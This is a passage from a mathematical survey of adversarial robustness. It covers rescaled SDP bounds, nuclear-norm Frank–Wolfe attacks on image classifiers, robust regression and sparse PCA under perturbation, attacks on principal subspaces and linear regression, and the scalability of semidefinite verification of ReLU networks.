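$$S_{ij}=\frac{J_{ij}}{\alpha_i\beta_j},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad y^\top J\delta=\sum_{ij}(\alpha_iy_i)\,S_{ij}\,(\beta_j\delta_j) .$$

In the lifted problem over two boxes with $\varepsilon=1$, the vectors for $\alpha_iy_i$ have squared lengths that add up to at most $\|\alpha\|_2^2$, and those for $\beta_j\delta_j$ to at most $\|\beta\|_2^2$. The SDP value is therefore at most

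$$\|\alpha\|_2\,\|\beta\|_2\,\|S\| .$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is the old bound $\sqrt{nk}\,\|J\|$.

For $J=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the attacker can gain at most 3, but the unscaled bound is $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2\cdot2=4$. With $\alpha=\beta=(\sqrt2,1)$, $S$ is the identity matrix and the bound falls to $\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt3\cdot1=3$.

The best rescaling always gives the SDP value exactly. Sinclair and Vivek (2022), in *Remarks on the Grothendieck norm*, derive this from the dual program,

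$$\min_{a,b}\;\tfrac12\Big(\sum_ia_i+\sum_jb_j\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{diag}(a)&J\\J^\top&\mathrm{diag}(b)\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

whose optimum is the SDP value. We can translate between the two problems directly:

- Given weights with $\|S\|=t$, the matrix with $tI$ in both diagonal blocks and $S$ beside them is positive semidefinite. Multiplying its rows and columns by the weights gives a feasible point of the dual with $a_i=t\alpha_i^2$ and $b_j=t\beta_j^2$. If we first scale $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to equal length, which doesn't change the bound, the dual objective is $t\|\alpha\|_2\|\beta\|_2$.
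- Given positive $a$ and $b$ that satisfy the constraint, the weights $\alpha_i=\sqrt{a_i}$ and $\beta_j=\sqrt{b_j}$ make $\|S\|\le1$. Their bound is at most $\sqrt{\sum_ia_i\sum_jb_j}$, which can't exceed the average of the two sums.

If $J$ has no negative entries and no empty row or column, the best weights are the square roots of the row sums and column sums. $A$ has row sums 3 and 9 and column sums 7 and 5. The rescaled matrix has spectral norm 1, and the bound drops from 13.4 to $\sqrt{12}\cdot\sqrt{12}=12$, the true maximum. For the outputs $\delta_1+\delta_2$ and $\delta_1-\delta_2$, no weights can improve the bound, because the unscaled bound equals the SDP value of $2\sqrt2$.

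Sinclair and Vivek also show that trace duality yields a wider family of bounds. If $J$ is an entrywise product, $J_{ij}=B_{ij}C_{ij}$, then the SDP value is at most $\|B\|_*\|C\|$. The objective is the inner product of $B$ with the matrix of entries $C_{ij}G_{ij}$, where $G_{ij}$ are the inner products of the unit vectors in the relaxation. By trace duality, this is at most $\|B\|_*$ times the spectral norm of that matrix, which is at most $\|C\|$ because multiplying the entries of $C$ by such inner products never increases its spectral norm. Rescaling is the special case in which $B=\alpha\beta^\top$ has rank one and nuclear norm $\|\alpha\|_2\|\beta\|_2$. More general splits never give a better bound than the best rescaling, but they can be easier to spot. For example, writing $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ as the entrywise product of itself and the identity gives the bound $3\cdot1=3$.

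### Weights for the displacement and for ReLU layers

For the displacement $\|J\delta\|_2$, only the columns need weights, as in the ellipsoid method of Awasthi, Jain and colleagues. Tropp shows that the best weights solve the dual of the maximum-cut SDP, so the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ applies to the resulting bound. Finding these weights is an eigenvalue problem because, when $\sum_j\beta_j^2=1$, the bound is at most $t$ exactly when $J^\top J-t^2\,\mathrm{diag}(\beta)^2$ has no positive eigenvalue. If a solver stops early and the largest eigenvalue is still $\eta>0$, adding $\eta$ to each of the $n$ diagonal entries of $t^2\,\mathrm{diag}(\beta)^2$ restores the condition and raises the bound to $\sqrt{t^2+n\eta}$. The eigenvalue dual used in training corrects for leftover eigenvalues in the same way.

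Tropp uses these weights to choose columns, and the argument implies that a minority of coordinates causes most of the looseness. The squared weights add up to 1, so at most half of them can exceed $2/n$. Drop the columns with those weights and call the rest $J'$. Then

$$\|J'\|\le\sqrt{\frac2n}\,\sqrt{\frac\pi2}\,\|J\|_{\infty\to2} ,$$

so even the unscaled bound $\sqrt n\,\|J'\|$ is at most $\sqrt\pi\approx1.77$ times the displacement an attacker can achieve with all the coordinates.

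Weights improve Lemma 1 too. Multiply the ReLU equation of unit $i$ by $\omega_i^2$ before adding the equations up in step 3, and give input $j$ the weight $\beta_j$. The same six steps then lead to

$$f_{\mathrm{SDP}}\;\le\;\|\beta\|_2\;\big\|\mathrm{diag}(\omega)\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\beta)^{-1}\big\|\;\big\|\mathrm{diag}(\omega)^{-1}c\big\|_2 .$$

For the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which has $W=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $c=(1,10)$, the unweighted lemma gives a bound of about 142. With $\beta=(1,1)$ and $\omega=(1/\sqrt{10},\sqrt{10})$, the three factors are $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt{20}$. Their product is 20, which the attack $x=(1,1)$ attains.

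## What if the attacker perturbs a whole matrix?

When the thing under attack is a matrix, the best perturbation depends on how the budget counts singular values. A greyscale image is a matrix of pixel values, and a data table has one row per sample and one column per feature. In both cases the attacker adds a matrix $\Delta$. Let $G$ hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries, so that a small $\Delta$ raises the loss by about $\langle G,\Delta\rangle$, and write $G=U\Sigma V^\top=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$. (These are the singular vectors of a single gradient laid out as an image, whereas the earlier attacks used those of a Jacobian.)

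The last two columns take the matrix $A$ of the earlier sections as the gradient, with $\varepsilon=1$.

| Norm limited to $\varepsilon$ | Best $\Delta$ | Gain | Rows of $\Delta$ for $A$ | Gain for $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $\varepsilon u_1v_1^\top$ | $\varepsilon\sigma_1$ | (0.22, 0.22), (0.67, 0.67) | 6.71 |
| Frobenius | $\varepsilon G/\lVert G\rVert_F$ | $\varepsilon\lVert G\rVert_F$ | (0.42, 0), (0.57, 0.71) | 7.07 |
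| Spectral | $\varepsilon UV^\top$ | $\varepsilon\sum_i\sigma_i$ | (0.89, −0.45), (0.45, 0.89) | 8.94 |

Trace duality proves the first and last rows, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality proves the middle row. The three attacks mirror those on a linear classifier, with singular values in place of coordinates. Under a nuclear-norm budget, the attacker puts the whole perturbation in the top singular direction of $G$, and under a spectral-norm budget, every singular value of $\Delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon$. For the other Schatten norms (the $p$-norms of the singular values), the attacker uses the singular vectors of $G$ and chooses the singular values of $\Delta$ by the same Hölder formula as before.

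The same $\varepsilon$ allows very different amounts of change under different norms. For $A$, the matrix $UV^\top$ has Frobenius norm $\sqrt2$, so its gain per unit of Frobenius norm is 6.32, less than for the other two attacks. For a full-rank $224 \times 224$ image, the Frobenius norm of the spectral attack is about 15 times that of the nuclear one.

### The Frank–Wolfe attack on images

A neural network's loss is nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the attack proceeds. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, handle this with Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe's 1956 algorithm. For a nuclear budget, the algorithm starts from $\Delta_0=0$ and proceeds as follows.

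1. Compute the gradient matrix $G_t$ of the loss at the current image $x+\Delta_t$.
2. Find its top singular vectors $u$ and $v$ with the Lanczos method, and set $S_t=\varepsilon uv^\top$. This is the best attack on the linearised loss.
3. Choose a step size $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1. If $M$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, a safe choice is $\langle G_t,S_t-\Delta_t\rangle/(M\|S_t-\Delta_t\|_F^2)$, cut off at 1.
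4. Replace the perturbation by the weighted average $\Delta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)\Delta_t+\gamma_tS_t$.
5. After the last round, clip all pixel values to the valid range.

Each round adds one rank-one matrix, so after $t$ rounds the perturbation has rank at most $t$. It stays within the budget because an average of two matrices in the nuclear-norm ball is also in the ball. PGD must project onto the ball after each step, which requires a full singular value decomposition instead of one pair of singular vectors.

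However, clipping can push the perturbation over its nuclear-norm budget. If $\Delta$ is a 2 by 2 matrix of ones, its nuclear norm is 2. If one of the four pixels is already at full brightness, clipping sets the corresponding entry of $\Delta$ to zero, and the nuclear norm rises to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$.

Kazemi and colleagues also confine the attack to parts of an image. They divide the pixels into regions and limit the sum of the perturbation's nuclear norms over the regions to $\varepsilon$, so each round changes only one region. Their rule picks the region where the gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but by trace duality it should pick the one where the gradient has the largest spectral norm. For example, if the gradient has singular values 2 and 2 in one region and 3 and 0 in another, the published rule picks the first region and gains $2\varepsilon$, while picking the second would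 gain $3\varepsilon$.

### What the image experiments found

The main tests used networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, against box attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives the accuracy remaining after 20 rounds of each attack.

| Network | No attack | Frank–Wolfe, budget 1 | Frank–Wolfe, budget 3 | PGD, box of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.3% | 44.3% | 3.1% | 50.0% |
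| WideResNet | 85.1% | 43.2% | 2.8% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 41.0% | 2.6% | 53.0% |

On ResNet-18, the Frank–Wolfe attack with budget 1 succeeded on about 46% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 39% for PGD and 96% for the attack with budget 3. However, the perturbations at budget 3 were twice as long as PGD's, with an average Euclidean length of 3.37 against 1.68. The authors judged by eye that changes to CIFAR-10 images are invisible at a budget of 1, but they make no such claim for 3. The comparison at budget 1 is more informative because those perturbations were shorter than PGD's, with an average length of 1.38, and still succeeded slightly more often.

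Even that doesn't show that the advantage comes from low rank, because PGD was confined to the box of perturbations that the networks had been trained to resist, while the Frank–Wolfe attack was not. A Euclidean attack of length 1.38 would have been the natural control.

On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 38.3% accuracy under a nuclear-norm budget of 1 and 42.1% under PGD with a box of 2/255, although PGD's perturbations were twice as long. A box attack tends to change every pixel, including those that hardly matter, so the length of its perturbation is a poor measure of how much change was needed. Adversarially trained networks for MNIST held up much better, with the accuracy of a small convolutional network falling only from 98.4% to 92.8% at a budget of 3.

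Kazemi and colleagues also attacked ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in by assuming that natural images are approximately low-rank. If the defence works by removing perturbations that are not low-rank, a low-rank attack should have an advantage. But PGD reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with ME-Net to 5.0%, while the low-rank Frank–Wolfe attack reduced it to 29.7% with a budget of 1 and 4.0% with a budget of 3.

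### Do ordinary certificates cover a nuclear budget?

Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) warn in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the work, that certificates for ordinary vector norms may mean little for other perturbation sets. This is true of box certificates, because a perturbation of nuclear norm $r$ can put all its change on one pixel. A certificate for 0.1 per pixel therefore covers nuclear norms only up to 0.1. But a Euclidean certificate of radius $r$ also covers every perturbation of nuclear norm up to $r$, because a matrix's Frobenius norm never exceeds its nuclear norm.

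The 2021 experiments seem to contradict this. A ResNet-18 protected by randomised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 52.3% at Euclidean radius 0.25, yet its accuracy under the nuclear attack with budget 0.25 was 48.7%. This is probably because the budget applied to each colour channel separately. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, Kazemi and colleagues report an average nuclear norm of 0.91 for perturbations of average length 1.38, which is possible only if 0.91 is an average per channel. A perturbation with a nuclear norm of 0.25 in each of three channels can have a total length of $0.25\sqrt3\approx0.43$, well outside the certified radius.

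### Robust least squares

For data tables, the oldest result concerns linear regression and needs no linearisation. Let $X$ be the table, $y$ the targets, $w$ the weights and $r=Xw-y$ the residual, the vector of prediction errors. An attacker who replaces $X$ by $X+\Delta$ changes the residual to $r+\Delta w$. If the spectral norm of $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|r+\Delta w\|_2\;\le\;\|r\|_2+\|\Delta w\|_2\;\le\;\|r\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

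The attack

$$\Delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{r\,w^\top}{\|r\|_2\|w\|_2}$$

reaches this bound, because $\Delta w$ then points along $r$ and has length $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. (If $r=0$, any unit vector can replace $r/\|r\|_2$.) The worst residual is therefore the old one plus the budget times the length of the weights, as Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret showed in 1997. The attack has rank one and its only non-zero singular value is $\varepsilon$, so its spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms are equal, and all three budgets give the same worst case. If the attacker can also change $y$ under the same joint budget, $y$ acts as one more column with weight $-1$, and $\|w\|_2$ becomes $\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+1}$.

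The singular vectors of this attack are the directions of the residual and of the weights. Those of $X$ play no part.

Choosing weights that do best in the worst case means minimising $\|r\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, a convex problem. Setting the gradient to zero (for non-zero $r$ and $w$) gives

$$X^\top r+\varepsilon\,\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|w\|_2}\,w=0 ,$$

which is the equation of ridge regression, the standard method that penalises squared weights, with a penalty of $\varepsilon\|r\|_2/\|w\|_2$. The penalty grows with the size of the errors and doesn't have to be set by hand, although $\varepsilon$ does.

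### When robustness equals regularisation

Dimitris Bertsimas and Martin Copenhaver generalised this in 2018. They measure the residual by any norm $g$ and the weights by any norm $h$, and limit the operator norm of $\Delta$ from $h$ to $g$, so that $g(\Delta z)\le\varepsilon h(z)$ for every $z$. The worst residual is then exactly $g(r)+\varepsilon h(w)$. The upper bound again follows from the triangle inequality. The matrix $\Delta=\varepsilon\,ra^\top/g(r)$, which also has rank one, attains it when $a$ has dual norm one and $a^\top w=h(w)$.

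If the budget does not fit the norm of the residual, the penalty may be only an upper bound. Two natural budgets for a table show how the fit can differ. One limits the Euclidean length of every column of $\Delta$, so the attacker can corrupt each feature by the same amount. The other limits the length of every row, so each sample has its own budget. He, Wang and Yang (2024), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations*, work out which vectors $\Delta w$ the attacker can produce. With column budgets, they form a ball of radius $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, because the attacker can point all columns of $\Delta$ the same way, up to sign. With row budgets, they form a box, because each entry of $\Delta w$ depends only on its own row of $\Delta$ and can have any magnitude up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

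For $X=A$, $w=(1,1)$ and $y=(0,5)$, the residual is $(3,4)$, with length 5. A budget of $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives:

| Budget | Length of the worst residual | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table | $\lVert r\rVert_2+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ | 5.71 |
| Each column | $\lVert r\rVert_2+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | 6 |
| Each row | length of the vector with entries $\lvert r_i\rvert+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ | 5.99 |

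The column limit is the operator norm from $\|\cdot\|_1$ to $\|\cdot\|_2$. Its output norm matches the Euclidean norm of the residual, so it gives an exact penalty, which defines the square-root Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. The row limit is the operator norm from $\|\cdot\|_2$ to $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, which would match only if we measured the residual by its largest entry. With $n$ samples, the penalty $\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\|w\|_2$ gives an upper bound, which is 6 here. The bound is exact when all the errors have the same size.

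The row budget gives the per-sample attack of the earlier sections. Squaring the worst-case residual puts the penalty inside the square of each error, giving $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2$. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* states that training against such attacks has a practical advantage over the ordinary Lasso, because one can choose a good $\varepsilon$ without knowing how noisy the data are.

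### Principal components that survive an attack

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which data vary most. For a centred table, these are the top right singular vectors of $X$, and the variance along a unit vector $v$ is $\|Xv\|_2^2/n$. He and colleagues let an attacker reduce this variance and look for the direction that keeps the most, allowing at most $k$ non-zero entries in $v$ so that people can interpret it. The attacker can reach the same vectors $\Delta v$ as in regression but now uses them to shrink $Xv$. With column budgets of $\varepsilon$, the variance left is

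$$\frac1n\big(\|Xv\|_2-\varepsilon\|v\|_1\big)^2 ,$$

or zero if the bracket is negative. The penalty on $\|v\|_1$ favours directions with few large entries.

Suppose the true direction has a few strong entries, which carry most of its length, and many weak ones. He and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, the best direction first recovers the true direction, then keeps only the strong entries, and finally carries too little information to be useful. Simulations with 100 features, five of which mattered, showed the same sequence.

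Row budgets affect the choice of direction less. The attacker can move each sample's projection $x_i^\top v$ towards zero by up to $\varepsilon$. If the data are Gaussian and the sample is unlimited, this does not change the best direction, because the variance left after the attack increases with the original variance. With few samples, the best direction can change. Suppose the two samples are $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$. The direction of greatest variance is $(\tfrac{\sqrt3}2,\tfrac12)$, halfway between them, and both projections on it are $\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\approx0.87$. If $\varepsilon$ is slightly larger than this, the attacker can reduce both projections to zero. The best direction is then towards one of the samples, because the attacker can only reduce that sample's projection from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$.

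*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) applies the attack to the compressed sample. Its method, AdvPCA, reconstructs each sample $x$ from several numbers $\beta_j^\top x$ and lets the attacker shift the $j$-th by up to $\delta_j\|\beta_j\|_1$, the most that a box attack of size $\delta_j$ on the input could shift it. With one component, this is the same as the attack on the input from the first section. With several, the attacker is stronger, because one change to the input can rarely push all the numbers to their limits at once, but the problem separates into one robust regression for each component and avoids the hard maximisation over a box.

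The attack here is a way of obtaining sparse components, and the authors say explicitly that they aren't trying to protect PCA against outliers. If the attack is too strong, all the weights in $\beta_j$ become zero. When the regression target is the $j$-th ordinary component, this happens from

$$\delta_{\max}=\sigma_j\,\frac{\|v_j\|_\infty}{\|u_j\|_1}$$

on, which is 3.75 for the first component of $A$. The method sets $\delta_j=\delta_{\max}\sqrt{\ln d/n}$ for $d$ features, so the user has nothing to tune. On 504 lines of wheat with 55,067 genetic markers, 25 such components reconstructed unseen plants about as well as the rival methods did, and they used fewer markers. The rivals ran with default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the difference.

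### Moving the principal components

So far the attacker has acted on fixed weights or a fixed direction. If the victim fits the model after the attack, the top singular vector can be useless to the attacker. Adding a positive multiple of $u_1v_1^\top$ to a table strengthens its first principal component but doesn't change the direction of any component.

Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, find the attack that most changes the subspace spanned by the victim's first $k$ principal components. The attacker can add any matrix $\Delta$ with Frobenius norm at most $\eta$ to the data. They measure the change by the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces, which is 90 degrees when some direction in the old subspace is perpendicular to the entire new one.

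What matters is the gap between $\sigma_k$, the weakest singular value the victim keeps, and $\sigma_{k+1}$, the strongest one discarded. By lowering $\sigma_k$ and raising $\sigma_{k+1}$ by $\eta/\sqrt2$ each, the attacker closes the gap at

$$\eta=\frac{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}{\sqrt2}.$$

With any larger budget, the attacker can swap the two components, which makes the angle 90 degrees. An attacker restricted to rank-one changes can't move both values this way, so it needs a budget of $\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$.

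Below the threshold, the best attack mixes the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th singular directions and leaves all others alone. The solution of Li and colleagues runs through several auxiliary quantities, but it simplifies to

$$\sin2\theta=\frac{2\eta\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_{k+1}^2-\eta^2}}{\sigma_k^2-\sigma_{k+1}^2} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the largest angle. For $A$ with $k=1$ and $\eta=1$, the right-hand side is $2\sqrt{49}/40=0.35$, so the attacker can turn the first component by 10.2 degrees. An optimal attack is

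$$\Delta\approx0.92\,u_1v_2^\top+0.31\,u_2v_1^\top-0.20\,u_1v_1^\top+0.16\,u_2v_2^\top .$$

Most of the budget goes into the first term, which tilts the strongest pattern in the data towards $v_2$. The last two terms bring the singular values closer together, so the tilt has more effect. The best rank-one attack achieves 9.7 degrees.

As the budget approaches the threshold ($\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ for $A$), the angle given by the formula approaches 45 degrees. Just beyond the threshold, it jumps to 90 degrees. This happens because the attacker can make the two singular values equal at the threshold. All directions in the plane of their singular vectors are then equally good for the victim, so a tiny further change determines the result.

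Li and colleagues saw the effect of the jump in real data. They predicted the octane rating of 60 gasoline samples from their spectra at 401 wavelengths, using the first four principal components. Accuracy fell as the budget grew and collapsed when the budget reached $(\sigma_4-\sigma_5)/\sqrt2$.

### Breaking a regression

When the victim refits a linear regression, the smallest singular value sets the breaking point. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, consider an attacker who wants to change one coefficient by adding a rank-one matrix of Frobenius norm at most $\eta$ to the table. With $m$ features and a table of full column rank, the fitted weights are

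$$w=\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{u_i^\top y}{\sigma_i}\,v_i .$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes the direction with the smallest singular value the most sensitive. An attacker whose budget reaches $\sigma_m$ can bring $\sigma_m$ arbitrarily close to zero by subtracting a multiple of $u_mv_m^\top$, so the coefficient in that direction can grow without limit.

For $X=A$ and $y=(6,3)$, the weights are $(2,-1)$ and $\sigma_2\approx2.24$. Subtracting $2u_2v_2^\top$ reduces the smallest singular value to 0.24, and refitting then gives weights of about $(14.7,-13.7)$. If the weights stay fixed, an attacker with a budget of 2 can increase the length of the residual by at most $2\sqrt5\approx4.5$, by the robust least-squares bound.

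For budgets below $\sigma_m$, Li and colleagues write the attack as $cd^\top$ and optimise $c$ and $d$ in turn. Each step optimises a ratio of two quadratics, which they can do exactly even though the ratio isn't convex. The procedure converges to a critical point of the whole problem, though not necessarily to the best attack.

An attacker who can only add one new sample $(x_0,y_0)$ has less power. The new sample adds $x_0x_0^\top$ to $X^\top X$, which can never make a singular value smaller, so the coefficients stay finite at every budget. The change in a chosen coefficient is again a ratio of quadratics. Li and colleagues turn it into a single quadratic over an ellipsoid, like the lifted problems that lose nothing, and obtain the best sample from one eigenvector. With one feature, $X^\top X=1$ and an original coefficient of 0, a sample of length $\eta$ can change the coefficient by at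 most

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2\sqrt{1+\eta^2}} ,$$

or about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large.

Such an attack may also disturb the other coefficients and so attract attention. If the attacker wants to keep those nearly unchanged, the objective has degree four, and a single eigenvector no longer gives the solution. Li and colleagues then use sum-of-squares relaxations, which can also certify ReLU networks, and report that a very low relaxation order was enough to find the global optimum in their examples.

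## How large a network can these relaxations handle?

Solvers for the full ReLU relaxation reach roughly 10,000 neurons, and bounds derived from it that take less computation have certified a network with about 65,000. The obstacle is the size of the relaxation's matrix, which has a row for every input, every hidden unit and the constant. An MNIST classifier with one layer of 200 ReLUs therefore needs 985 rows and almost a million entries. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) counts 986 rows and reports that this is already close to the limit of MOSEK, a leading interior-point solver. MOSEK's worst-case running time grows as the sixth power of the number of rows.

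The sixth power comes from the linear system that an interior-point method solves at every step, which has one unknown per constraint. A matrix with $n$ rows can have on the order of $n^2$ constraints. The system then has $n^4$ coefficients, and solving it takes about $n^6$ operations, so doubling the network multiplies the time by 64. The ReLU SDP has only a few constraints per unit and should scale better, but storing the matrix alone still takes a lot of memory. For 65,000 neurons, it has more than four billion entries, which take up about 34 gigabytes in double precision.

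### Stopping early without losing the proof

Solvers rarely reach the exact optimum on large problems, but any allowed multipliers still give a proven bound, as in the two-layer certificate. A matrix $P$ that satisfies all the constraints is not enough for a proof, because its value may lie below the relaxation's optimum.

A solver that stops early usually returns multipliers that slightly violate the dual constraints, but two corrections together still give a valid bound. One sets negative multipliers of inequality constraints to zero. The other is the eigenvalue correction from the two-layer certificate. If the smallest eigenvalue of the dual matrix is $-\eta<0$ and the trace of $P$ is at most $R^2$, adding $\eta R^2$ to the bound makes it valid.

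### Eigenvalues in place of the matrix

Sumanth Dathathri, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and nine co-authors applied this idea to ReLU networks of any depth in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. Their method extends the eigenvalue dual of the two-layer certificate:

1. Bound every activation with a cheap method, and rescale it to lie between $-1$ and $1$. Let $x$ list all the rescaled activations.
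2. Multiply each ReLU and range condition by a multiplier and add it to the margin. The result is a quadratic, $c+g^\top x+\tfrac12x^\top Hx$, that is at least as large as the margin for all activations the network can produce.
3. Collect $g$ and $H$ in a matrix $M$ so that the quadratic equals $c+\tfrac12y^\top My$ with $y=(1,x)$. Choose a number $\kappa_i\ge0$ for each entry of $y$.
4. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M$. If it is $-\eta<0$, add $\eta$ to every $\kappa_i$.
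5. Record the bound $c+\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i$.
6. Move the multipliers and the original $\kappa$ a small step in the direction that lowers the bound, set negative values to zero, and return to step 2.

The bound holds because $y^\top My\le\sum_i\kappa_iy_i^2$ after step 4, and no $y_i^2$ exceeds 1. The program never stores $M$ because the Lanczos algorithm needs only products of $M$ with vectors, each of which takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of activations.

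One can stop after any round, but the eigenvalue in the last round must be accurate. Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so if it stops too soon, $\eta$ is too small and the bound may be false.

Dathathri and colleagues tested convolutional networks that were trained adversarially but not to be easy to verify. They certified 88% of images on MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 40% on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255. LP relaxations certified 1% and 6%. They also bounded the stability of an image-generating network's output. This property is quadratic, so it fits the relaxation directly, and the bounds were close to the worst cases that PGD found.

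### A thin factor of the matrix

Chiu and Zhang shrink the matrix by writing it as $P=UU^\top$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns. With $r=10$, the 200-unit classifier needs fewer than 10,000 numbers instead of about 485,000, and $P$ is automatically positive semidefinite. The drawback is that the problem in $U$ is no longer convex, so a solver may settle on a poor local optimum. The multipliers show whether this has happened:

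1. Start with a small $r$, such as 2, and run a standard nonlinear solver. It returns $U$ and a multiplier for every constraint.
2. Repair the multipliers as above and compute the bound.
3. If the smallest eigenvalue of the dual matrix is zero up to a small tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise add a column to $U$. The eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue gives a direction in which the new, larger $U$ can improve. Return to step 1.

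Guaranteeing that the method reaches the optimum can require the number of columns, $r$, to grow like $\sqrt n$, and the method then loses much of its advantage. In the experiments, however, ten or fewer columns reduced the gap to about $10^{-8}$.

Chiu and Zhang point out that limiting the rank makes the relaxation at least as tight as the SDP, and that a rank limit of one gives the original attack problem. But the dual problem is the same for every rank, so no bound certified from the multipliers can be tighter than the SDP's optimum.

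The method was tested on 1,000 MNIST images with perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The main competitor, α,β-CROWN, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time per image.

| Training and budget | Not broken by PGD | Low-rank SDP with ranges for hidden units | Low-rank SDP without these ranges | α,β-CROWN | Best LP |
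|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

For the adversarially trained network, only 12 images remain undecided at the smallest of these budgets. The last row shows that the SDP can also certify a network trained in the ordinary way, a case the 2018 experiments did not include.

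### Splitting the matrix by layers

The ReLU conditions only involve products within a layer or between neighbouring layers. A decomposed solver therefore keeps a separate matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, and requires each matrix to be positive semidefinite and to agree with the others where they overlap. A matrix completion theorem guarantees that the missing entries can then be filled in to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite, so the split itself does not loosen the relaxation.

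For a network with 784 inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 units, the undivided matrix has 1,785 rows. Splitting it gives one matrix with 885 rows and nine with 201 each. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to depth, but wide layers still require a lot of it. If the solver stops early, one can still get a valid bound by repairing each small dual matrix separately, using a limit on the trace of the corresponding block.

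LayerSDP (Batten et al., 2021) uses this structure and adds the LP's upper line for each unit, so its relaxation is at least as tight as the basic SDP.

### Deep networks leave the solver no room

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, by Ryota Ueda and colleagues, identifies a numerical problem that splitting by layers doesn't fix. Interior-point solvers rely on strictly feasible matrices, which have only positive eigenvalues, but the relaxation of a deep network can have no such matrices, even after one removes every unit known to be inactive.

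Ueda and colleagues measured how far a feasible matrix can be from singular by finding the largest number $t$ for which some feasible matrix has all its eigenvalues at least $t$. Their networks had 20 units per layer and took 5-by-5-pixel images. On MNIST, $t$ averaged $2\times10^{-5}$ with two layers and $3.5\times10^{-9}$ with eight. With ten or more layers, $t$ was indistinguishable from zero, even with 512-bit arithmetic. The solver finished 98% of the problems with eight layers, 18% with ten and none with sixteen.

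Part of the explanation is that a matrix's smallest eigenvalue can't exceed its smallest diagonal entry. The diagonal entry for a hidden unit represents the unit's squared output, which is small if its incoming weights and bias are small. One such unit is enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue small throughout the feasible set, and a deeper network is more likely to contain one. In tests that removed the constraints one at a time, the ReLU equation and the upper limits on hidden activations had the greatest effect.

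Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images, again with 20 units per layer. The table gives the share of problems the solver finished.

| Remedy | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ranges of hidden units | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Allow an error of 0.01 in the ReLU equation | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| Rescale the variables by their upper limits | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
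| Rescale the weights of each layer | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the equation by a leaky-ReLU condition | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| None, undivided SDP | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| None, LayerSDP | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

All five give valid bounds because each either loosens a condition or only changes the scale. Allowing an error in the ReLU equation weakened the bound considerably, but dropping the ranges barely changed it on average. Ueda and colleagues conclude that the ranges bring no benefit and harm the solver.

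There is good evidence that the ranges cause the harm, but other experiments contradict the claim that they bring no benefit. In Chiu and Zhang's table, leaving out the ranges cut the number of certified images from 381 to 187 on the ordinarily trained network. The 2018 certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues also depended on the ranges. Ueda and colleagues compared average bounds on very narrow networks and didn't count certified images. On wider networks, dropping the ranges may let the solver finish but leave the bound too loose to certify many images.

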